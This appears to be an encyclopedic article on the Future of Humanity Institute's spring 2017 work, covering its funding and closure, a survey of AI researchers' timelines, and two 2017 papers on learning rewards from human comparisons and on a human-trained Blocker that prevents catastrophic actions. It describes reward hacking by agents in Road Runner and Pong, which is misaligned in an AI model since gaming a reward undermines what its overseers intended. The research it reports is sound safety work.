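# The Future of Humanity Institute, April to June 2017

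## The institute in spring 2017 and its work on AI governance

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research center at the University of Oxford that studied the long-run prospects of humanity. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, and directed it until Oxford closed it in April 2024. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but also hired mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. In the early years its staff wrote mostly about human enhancement, but their focus gradually shifted to catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about machines that far surpass human intelligence, made the institute known well outside philosophy. FHI's *Annual Review 2016* gives the institute's size as around 24 people, a third more than a year earlier. This includes research associates,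 who had a formal tie to FHI but often had their main job elsewhere.

The main record of the Future of Humanity Institute in spring 2017 is its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), which covers April to June. The Future of Life Institute reposted it as *FHI Quarterly Update (July 2017)* (2017), dated 6 July. FHI's staff wrote the update for supporters and potential donors, so it is good evidence of who was doing what but rather weak evidence of how much the work mattered.

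FHI divided its work into four areas. Macrostrategy was the study of which considerations matter most for humanity's long-term future. In biorisk, FHI worked with institutions around the world to reduce the danger from especially harmful pathogens. AI safety was computer science research into techniques that make AI systems behave safely. AI strategy, which most people now call AI governance, was the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI.

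On the safety side, Owain Evans and his team finished a paper that spring on using human intervention to keep a learning system from catastrophic mistakes, a problem that would exist even if only one careful laboratory were building AI. On the strategy side, Miles Brundage began a paper on AI safety agreements that the parties could verify and enforce, and took part in a workshop on AI and nuclear security at RAND, an American think tank. His work addressed a problem that exists because there are several laboratories, in rival companies and countries, and each may cut corners if it expects the others to. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the institute, Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, writes that it took up governance because developers might not use a solution to the technical problem even if somebody found one.

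### Money, space and people

In its update for the first quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported a grant of about £1.7m from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that became its most important funder. (Sandberg gives £1.6m, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives $1,995,425. The discrepancy is probably due to exchange rates.) The institute expected to spend about £1.3m that year, so the grant alone would have covered about sixteen months. With pledged income included, it expected its money to last until early 2020. It had also secured 50% more office space, which it planned to share with a proposed Institute for Effective Altruism.

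The quarter's staff changes do not suggest that the AI strategy group was growing. Its only newcomer was Clare Lyle, a research intern who worked with Brundage, while AI safety took on three interns. FHI's two new employees were Tanya Singh, a temporary administrator, and Laura Pomarius, a web officer. Kathryn Mecrow was moving to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Sebastian Farquhar, who worked on policy and on the funding of the field, was leaving for a doctorate at Oxford.

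The budget did not change either. The first-quarter update gives the £1.3m forecast, the allowance for "three new hires but no further growth" and the early 2020 date in nearly the same words, so the three hires were part of an existing plan rather than an expansion decided on that spring.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) said that it would probably spend any further money on machine learning, technical AI safety and AI strategy, although the only applications it invited that summer were for safety internships. In its review of 2016, it had promised to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus in 2017" and to recruit a leading international relations specialist from a top American university. The description fits Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who was already an FHI research associate. Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager, had by then set up a Global Politics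 of AI Research Group with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Most of them received little or no salary for this work, so more people around the institute were working on these questions than its payroll shows.

### What the strategists worked on

Farquhar had documented the shortage of such people in February. In a guest post for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), he added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk from superintelligent machines: $1.75m for 2014, about $3.3m for 2015 and about $6.6m for 2016. In 2016 the total doubled, but budgets for AI strategy rose by only about 20%. FHI, with the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre that Bostrom directed there, was the only large center for strategy. Farquhar thought strategy had probably lagged because the route into non-technical work is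 harder to specify than the route into technical work, and he suggested that an existing university might build a master's or doctoral course for the purpose.

The real gap was probably smaller than in Farquhar's figures. He assumed that a safety researcher in industry cost about $300,000 a year, and several people had just moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. Each move raised technical spending a good deal without adding a researcher. Farquhar noted this himself and called the industry estimates very rough.

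Brundage wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* to help more people enter the field. It was published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, and was new when Wiblin (2017) interviewed him on 6 June for *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. The guide defines AI policy as the analysis and practice of society's decisions about AI, including companies' decisions. It uses "strategy" for the largest of these questions, such as whether control of AI should be concentrated or widely shared. By Brundage's estimate, less than a tenth of the work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. Driverless cars and drones got far more attention. He wanted people to start early because solutions take a long time to implement, because governments and firms would later have fixed interests to defend, and because AI might advance suddenly.

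Brundage distinguished between research, jobs inside government and industry, advocacy, and recruiting others. For the time being he ranked research above advocacy, since there were few good proposals to advocate. He advised newcomers to learn a little about several disciplines and at least one in depth, and to read about three AI papers a week, so that they could talk to AI researchers as informed outsiders. He also considered experience in or near government important, because books don't cover much of what one needs to know, such as who makes decisions and which subjects are not open to discussion. He thought people with technical training in AI were especially valuable in policy because so few of them went into it.

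He also warned readers that they could make things worse. Spreading the idea that machine intelligence gives a country an advantage over its rivals, while saying too little about cooperation, may help to start an arms race. Sloppy or sensational work could discredit the subject. He advised readers to discuss their ideas with experts first, which was sensible but left newcomers dependent on the small group he was trying to enlarge. 80,000 Hours has since added to the guide and marks it as likely to be out of date. Its list of employers now includes the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which FHI had not yet launched when the guide came out.

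Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, led a workshop on measures that people could put in place quickly if AI capabilities grew much faster than in the median expected case. FHI researchers had just helped to publish a survey in which machine learning experts gave a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years. The workshop was presumably motivated by the concern that plans suited to a wait of decades, such as a new degree course, would be of little use if the wait were three years. Bostrom had begun a related project in the first quarter, on what AI safety researchers could still do if artificial general intelligence were close. The institute reported no findings from the workshop.

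Flynn's project was described as "structuredly transparent crime detection using AI and encryption". Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that people learn what they need for a given purpose and nothing more. Suppose that the police want to know whether any of a million private messages contains plans for a bomb. Ordinarily they would have to read the messages to find out. Software that could search the messages while they stayed encrypted, and reveal only a match, would remove that need. Countries that wanted to check each other's AI laboratories would face much the same problem, which connects Flynn's project with Brundage's paper on verifiable agreements. FHI had been interested in structured transparency since at least 2016, and Sandberg lists a 2020 paper on it that Dafoe co-wrote.

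Lyle and Brundage were also working on a report about AI and security. This was almost certainly *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, since that report grew out of a workshop on "bad actors" that FHI had hosted a year earlier with more than thirty experts. More than fifty news outlets covered the report, and it probably reached more readers than anything else the strategy group was working on that spring.

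### From a loose team to a separate organization

The group grew slightly later. According to the third-quarter update from the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), Dafoe took a year's leave from Yale to work with FHI and organized the strategy team with Flynn. Ben Garfinkel was studying international governance. Tamay Besiroglu, an intern, used game theory to model races between AI developers, and Jade Leung joined as a doctoral student to work on global governance of AI. Baobao Zhang, a Yale doctoral student then visiting Oxford, surveyed public attitudes toward AI regulation. Most of these people were students, interns or on leave from another university, which may explain how the team could expand on a budget with room for three hires.

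In its update for the last quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom and Dafoe would co-direct and which would focus mainly on future advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that had funded Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, says the program evolved from that center. A group photograph of the new program in Sandberg's history shows nine people, including Singh and Pomarius, so the spring's hires may have done more for AI governance than their job titles imply.

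The program, which called itself GovAI and later took the name Center for the Governance of AI, was still small. According to its annual report for 2018, it had five full-time researchers and produced more than ten pieces of research, including Dafoe's research agenda for the field and a study of China's AI plans by Jeffrey Ding. FHI won £13.3m from Open Philanthropy in 2018, about eight times the 2017 grant, and its staff peaked at around 40 just before the pandemic. The governance team became the largest in the institute. In 2021 it left the university and became an independent organization. Sandberg writes that it did so to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy's administration. In April 2024 he ranked it among the leading institutions in its field. He was a colleague and not a neutral judge, but GovAI was still operating after FHI had closed.

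### The closure

According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty froze fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Most of the harm to the institute came from the freeze. Much of the £13.3m remained unspent. Singh, the temporary administrator of 2017, stayed for five years and rose to senior posts. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that when Singh left in June 2022, headcount was back to what it had been when she arrived.

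Former staff blame the faculty for FHI's closure. They had a joke unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The university has said publicly that it regularly reviews how best to organize research and that it made the decision after such a review. Bostrom told Ough, a journalist, that officials had privately given him a different reason, that they lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about the intelligence of Black people had played a part. By his account, officials said that it had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The university had suspended and investigated him when the email became public in January 2023, and that August it told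 him that it did not consider him a racist.

Some people on FHI's side thought the institute shared the blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter that criticized Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI invested too little in those relations and several times misjudged how its messages would be received. The Global Priorities Institute, a younger and more conventionally academic center in the same faculty, was still running when Ough wrote in November 2024, so an institute that took more trouble over the faculty's rules, or that looked more like philosophy, could evidently survive them. The faculty's reasons for imposing the freeze are less clear. The university answered Ough's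 detailed questions with the statement it had already published, and Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment.

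## The survey of when AI will outperform people

FHI's most discussed publication of the quarter was a survey in which machine learning researchers estimated when machines would outperform people. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it with Evans and Dafoe of FHI and Baobao Zhang. The team credited Bostrom with inspiring the work. They collected the answers in May and June 2016 and posted the paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, in May 2017. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world that year.

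### How the team collected and combined the forecasts

The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. The team paid them to complete the questionnaire, which took about 12 minutes. The invitation didn't mention the subject of the questions, because people with strong views on the future of AI might then have been more likely to respond. Each person received a random selection of the questions.

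The forecasting questions came in two forms. Some respondents gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. Others gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In both cases, the team fitted a gamma curve to the three points from each person. This is a smooth curve that rises from zero toward 100% over time. The team then averaged everyone's curves year by year.

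Suppose Ana gives an event an even chance of happening within 20 years, and Ben gives it an even chance within 100. If both forecasts follow the simplest kind of gamma curve, the chance that the event has not yet happened halves every 20 years for Ana and every 100 for Ben. After 40 years, Ana's curve is at 75% and Ben's is at 24%. The average of the two curves reaches 50% after about 41 years, although the average of their two dates is 60 years. It reaches 10% after only about five years, when Ben still gives the event less than a 4% chance. A combined forecast can therefore include a substantial early probability that only the respondents who expect the event soonest would accept. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment calls.

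### What the researchers expected

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone would use them. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Bostrom had only required that a machine be able to work in most professions as well as a typical person. A smaller group of respondents answered a question about full automation of labor, the point at which people could build machines for any occupation "to carry out the task better and more cheaply than human workers".

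The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within 9. Full automation of labor had a 50% chance within 122 years and a 10% chance within 20. The nine-year figure reflects a minority of respondents who expected HLMI early. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which gives the results in more detail, reports that respondents asked when HLMI would have a 10% chance gave a median answer of 15 years, while those asked for the chance within ten years gave a median of 1%.

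Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Many of the Asian graduates had since moved elsewhere, so the gap isn't simply a difference between today's Chinese and American laboratories. Citation count and seniority did not predict when respondents expected HLMI. The 45-year figure is therefore an average of quite different expectations, and few respondents may have held it.

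The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less. Before the survey, it had been hard to tell whether the researchers who voiced such worries were a loud minority. Grace thought the 5% was especially notable, but acknowledged that people may misuse small probabilities.

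### How much the wording mattered

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. HLMI should therefore come no earlier than full automation of labor. The respondents put it 77 years earlier, a larger gap than the one between Asia and North America. The medians that AI Impacts published for the separate questions make the inconsistency plainer still:

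| What respondents had to forecast | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Full automation of labor | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |

Taken literally, the answers imply that machines would be able to do every task ten years before they could do the respondents' own job. People who answered the question about full automation had first considered the four occupations in the table and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not bring to mind, though this is a guess. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that repeats of the survey in 2022 and 2023 gave the same result, and write that they do not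 know the cause.

The two forms of question also produced different answers, though both ask for points on the same probability curve. Respondents asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. (The second question was meant to say 50 years, but a typo changed it to 40, which happened to make the answers easier to compare.) The team knew of no good evidence on which form leads to better forecasts, so it averaged the two. That was reasonable, but a different mix of questions would have produced a different headline result.

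Most readers saw the results as a list of dates in the paper's abstract: translation by 2024, high-school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, a bestselling book by 2049, and surgery by 2053. The list mixes occupations with narrow tasks, which came from separate sets of questions. AI Impacts later warned that readers of the paper's timeline might conclude that AI research is harder than mathematical research, when the survey had asked about AI research as a whole job and mathematical research as a single task.

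### Whether to trust the respondents

Four out of five of the researchers did not respond. To check whether they differed from respondents, the team looked up 399 of them and found that they averaged 4,528 citations, against about 2,740 for respondents, and 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6. The paper calls these differences small, which understates them, but they probably had little effect on the results, because neither trait was associated with earlier or later forecasts of HLMI. Public profiles don't reveal people's opinions, so this check could not rule out that worried or excitable people had answered more often. The 2023 survey offers some reassurance, at least about the risk figures. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or something similar, the same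 as everyone else.

Even a perfect sample of experts may forecast badly. Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, which look harder still to predict. The team replied that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular over long periods, that several measures of AI performance showed similar trends, and that the average of many guesses tends to beat a random individual's guess. But regular trends are as good a reason to extrapolate directly as to survey researchers, and averaging does not remove errors that the whole field shares. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that experts cannot have a track record of forecasting human-level AI, since it has not arrived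 before.

Grace has since made a more modest case for the surveys. She argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than unstated ones. The answers also refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The team included 32 milestones, such as transcribing speech and winning at poker, partly so that others could check the respondents' judgment within a few years. Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023. The survey defined a task as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could accomplish it in less than a year, so he used the forecasts for the first five and a half years and allowed one more year for someone to demonstrate the result publicly. He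 judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones, while the respondents' probabilities implied about nine.

He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had shortened all their timelines by the same factor.

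So the respondents had judged the overall pace well, but it is less clear that they knew which milestones would come first. Giving every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although nobody could have known that number in advance. Levermore also tended to round probabilities down, which somewhat worsened the researchers' score. When he shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the respondents knew something about the order, but he tried only one shuffle. He noted that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the respondents expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

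The respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Nobody seems to have published a full score of the milestones as of that date. A few are worded clearly enough to judge, and based on those, the split Levermore noticed seems to have become much wider.

The survey asked when AI would "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam competition, a six-hour mathematics exam for undergraduates. The combined forecast was 33.8 years, or early 2050. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 exam, with proofs that a computer could check, and finished 8 of them within the exam time. The best student scored 110 points out of 120 and the median student 2, according to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical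 Competition* (2026). Eight solutions would have earned at most 80 points, so the best students still did better within the time limit. However, the milestone's description does not mention a time limit, and without one AxiomProver outperformed every student, about 24 years earlier than forecast.

A harder milestone was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" that top journals would publish, including "generating the theorems to prove". The forecast was 43.4 years, or late 2059. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Those hundreds alone are more than enough to meet the part of the milestone that concerns proofs, some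 33 years early. They don't settle whether AI can also generate its own theorems, since people had posed the famous problems long before.

These dates marked a 50% chance, so a date that was wrong by many years need not mean that respondents had ruled the outcome out. But among those asked for the probability within ten years, the median answer was 5% for each of the two mathematical milestones. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and the same advances in AI lie behind both milestones, so they are closer to one surprise than two. It was still a big surprise, even for people familiar with newer systems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the fourth in the series, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

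The forecast for robots, by contrast, was too early. Respondents expected a machine to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years, or by early 2022. Levermore judged the milestone unmet a year after that date, and the researchers who took part in the 2023 survey still placed it in the future. The total of 10 milestones was close to the expected nine because errors in both directions happened to cancel.

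### Later surveys

When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 738 researchers gave a combined forecast of 2060 for HLMI, one year earlier than the 2016 forecast. In October 2023, about fourteen months later, 2,778 researchers gave 2047. Grace had extended the invitations from two publication venues to six, but authors from the original two held much the same views as the rest, so the wider sample does not explain the change. The more likely cause was the arrival of ChatGPT and the other advances of those months. The forecast for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of the question still affected the answers. Researchers put HLMI 17 years away when asked for the year it would have a 50% chance of arriving, but 34 years away when asked for its chance of arriving within a given number of years, so the newer dates deserve the same caution as the old ones.

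Researchers' views on safety changed more steadily than their forecast dates. In 2023, 70% wanted research on the risks of AI to have higher priority, and 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, but the estimate for an extremely good outcome had halved since 2016, to 10%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two questions differ, so the higher figure only suggests that support for a slowdown has grown.

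People who follow AI forecasting closely tend to give much earlier dates. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a self-selected group that used the same definition of HLMI gave a median date of 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 an AI company will be able to replace all its human researchers with machines if nobody deliberately slows progress. In 2016, the survey's median respondent gave even odds that the job of AI researcher would be automated within 50 years.

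A broader panel remains more cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on other questions, said 2047. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In most respects this is easier to achieve than HLMI, which includes physical work and must be cheaper than people, yet the experts' date is three years later than the one from the 2023 survey.

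The panelists were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, which is also a narrower question than the headline suggests. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance, so without it, the chance of AGI would reach 50% somewhere in the later 2050s. The panelists' shorter-term forecasts already looked slow while the survey was open. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organization METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

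## Training AI systems with human preferences and human intervention

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the picture on a screen, and chooses an action, and its environment returns a number called the reward. The agent gradually adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as it can over time. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward. In a video game, the score can usually serve as the reward, which is one reason researchers in 2017 tested so many agents on old Atari games.

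Even a game's score can reward play that no human player would call good. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe an example from Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases a bird that earns points by eating birdseed. Agents learned to get the bird killed at a precise moment on the first level, because the game then made them repeat part of that level, where they could earn more points than on the harder second level.

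Tasks outside games often have no score. To train a robot to clean a table, a designer needs a reward that a computer can calculate from the robot's sensors. A simple rule, such as a point for every crumb that disappears from the camera's view, would also reward the robot for hiding crumbs under a plate.

Two papers from the middle of 2017 used human judgment to address different parts of this problem. In one, people compared examples of an agent's behavior to show it what they wanted. In the other, a person watched the agent and blocked actions that would have caused a disaster. People can compare behavior only after it has happened, so comparisons do little to prevent a mistake that must not happen even once. Blocking prevents the mistake, but somebody still has to supply a reward for the task.

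### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents using human comparisons of their behavior. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The method was intended for tasks that people can recognize when done well but can't necessarily demonstrate, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. A person could in principle reward each action, but these agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The team therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward.

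The agent starts out behaving roughly at random. The software shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The software discards the "can't tell" answers and fits the reward model to the rest. As the agent trains on the rewards that the model predicts, its behavior changes, which provides new clips for people to compare. These steps run at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for each answer.

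The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers for the first clip add up to A and those for the second add up to B, then

probability that the person prefers the first clip = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

where e is about 2.718. With totals of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the model means adjusting it until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. The team also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time. That lowers the 73% to 71%, and it keeps the model from ever being more than 95% sure of an answer.

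The team normally trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people about the pairs where the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

### What the comparisons could teach

The first tests used tasks with a known reward, which the team hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged figure walk, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. On the four-legged task, human comparisons worked even better than perfectly accurate artificial ones, apparently because people had been instructed to prefer a robot standing upright, which gave the agent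 a useful hint.

Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons for each. The agents learned a good deal on most of them but often fell short of agents that could see the score. With human feedback, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It did better in the racing game Enduro. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely learns that overtaking earns points, but people gave the agent credit for getting closer. DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), calls the Enduro result superhuman and says that the method failed completely in Qbert and Breakout. The paper, however, reports some progress in Breakout with artificial feedback.

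The team then tried behaviors for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. An agent in the driving game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviors themselves, and each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run. The paper therefore shows that a small amount of human feedback can be enough to teach such behaviors, but it is weaker evidence that untrained people could teach them.

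People judged about 0.1% of what the agents did, according to the conference version by Christiano and colleagues. Contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. For an Atari game, the team estimated costs of about $36 for human labor, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for computing. They concluded that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons. DeepMind said in its announcement that the number would have to fall before the method could handle real-world problems. Both claims may be right, since judging real work can take much longer than judging a two-second clip of Pong.

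The most instructive failure occurred when the team collected all the comparisons before training began. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Leike and colleagues explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that no person has judged. If an estimate is too high, the agent learns to seek out those situations, which is called reward hacking. A learned reward can go wrong in much the same way as a handwritten one. The team's remedy was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training.

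### How far this was FHI's work

FHI was connected to the paper mainly through Leike. FHI announced in its summer 2016 update that it had hired him, and by spring 2017 he was working at DeepMind and was still an FHI research associate. The paper lists only DeepMind as his affiliation. The team also thanked Owain Evans of FHI for reading a draft. Filan (2021) introduced Christiano as an FHI research associate in a December 2021 podcast interview, but it is unclear whether he had any tie to the institute in 2017.

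FHI did not present the paper as its own. Its updates for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2017 leave the paper out, although the second-quarter update covers other work by Leike. FHI's publications list includes *Trial without Error* and another of Leike's papers from those months, but not this one. Sandberg doesn't cite it in his account of FHI's research on AI risk. FHI and DeepMind were holding monthly seminars on AI safety at the time, so the two groups knew each other's ideas well, but the credit for the paper belongs to OpenAI and DeepMind.

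### Blocking dangerous actions

The paper that FHI did claim came from Evans's team and appeared in July 2017. William Saunders and Girish Sastry, who co-wrote it, were interns at FHI, and their co-author Andreas Stuhlmüller was at Stanford. The paper starts from the problem that most reinforcement learning agents avoid a harmful action only after they have tried it, or something like it, and received a bad reward. That is acceptable in a video game but not in a car that might hit a pedestrian.

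In the team's scheme, a person sits between the agent and its environment. The agent proposes an action, and the person either allows it or replaces it with a safe one and penalizes the agent. The software records every situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The team then uses these records to train a second network, the Blocker, to make the same decisions. Once the Blocker does well on examples it did not see in training, it can replace the person permanently. Since failing to block a disastrous action is much worse than blocking a harmless one, the team set the Blocker to intervene even when it was fairly unsure.

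The team tested the scheme on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Saunders and Sastry supervised the agent themselves for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

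Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had worked at first but failed late in training, when the agent reached situations that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled examples and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A few careless labels had therefore made the Blocker much less effective.

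The Blocker has to stay even after the agent has received many penalties. The team compared the scheme with agents that still received very large penalties for catastrophes but were no longer stopped from causing them. Their catastrophe rate fell but did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred episodes. The attempts became rarer when the team switched off learning, and stopped once the agent also always took the action it rated most highly. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent that keeps learning loses what it had learned about actions it no longer takes, and has to repeat the mistake to learn the lesson again.

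The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from, including one that the team had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. A laboratory could therefore have humans oversee one agent and reuse the resulting Blocker on many others, at least when the danger is as simple as entering a strip of the screen.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues doubted that their method would work in harder settings, mostly because of the human time it would take. They estimated this time by multiplying the seconds a person needs for each observation, the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker. In Pong these were 0.8, 166 and 120, which comes to almost four and a half hours.

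The middle number was low because a new agent blunders constantly. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to keep its paddle out of the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and the number had risen to about 100,000. If the team had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days around the clock, or more than a year of full-time work, because the overseer has to wait longer for something to block when the agent behaves better. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with ledges to fall from, the team estimated that the overseer would have to watch for at least a year.

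They suggested several ways to reduce the human time needed, such as agents that look for catastrophes early (perhaps in simulation), Blockers that learn from fewer examples, and software that calls the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. The last partly shifts the problem to the software, which must not miss any new danger either.

The experiments were also easier than most real cases in that the team chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Many real accidents become unavoidable long before they happen, and an overseer would need to understand the task well to see them coming. Some tasks are too fast for a person to step in.

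Robotics researchers have continued with this approach. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person remains ready to take over as a last resort. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot, whereas the 2017 Blocker learned from a fixed set of human decisions. According to the same paper, most other systems of this kind still rely on a human operator to monitor the robot and decide when to step in, so the labor problem that Evans's team measured remains.

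### The quarter's other work on AI safety

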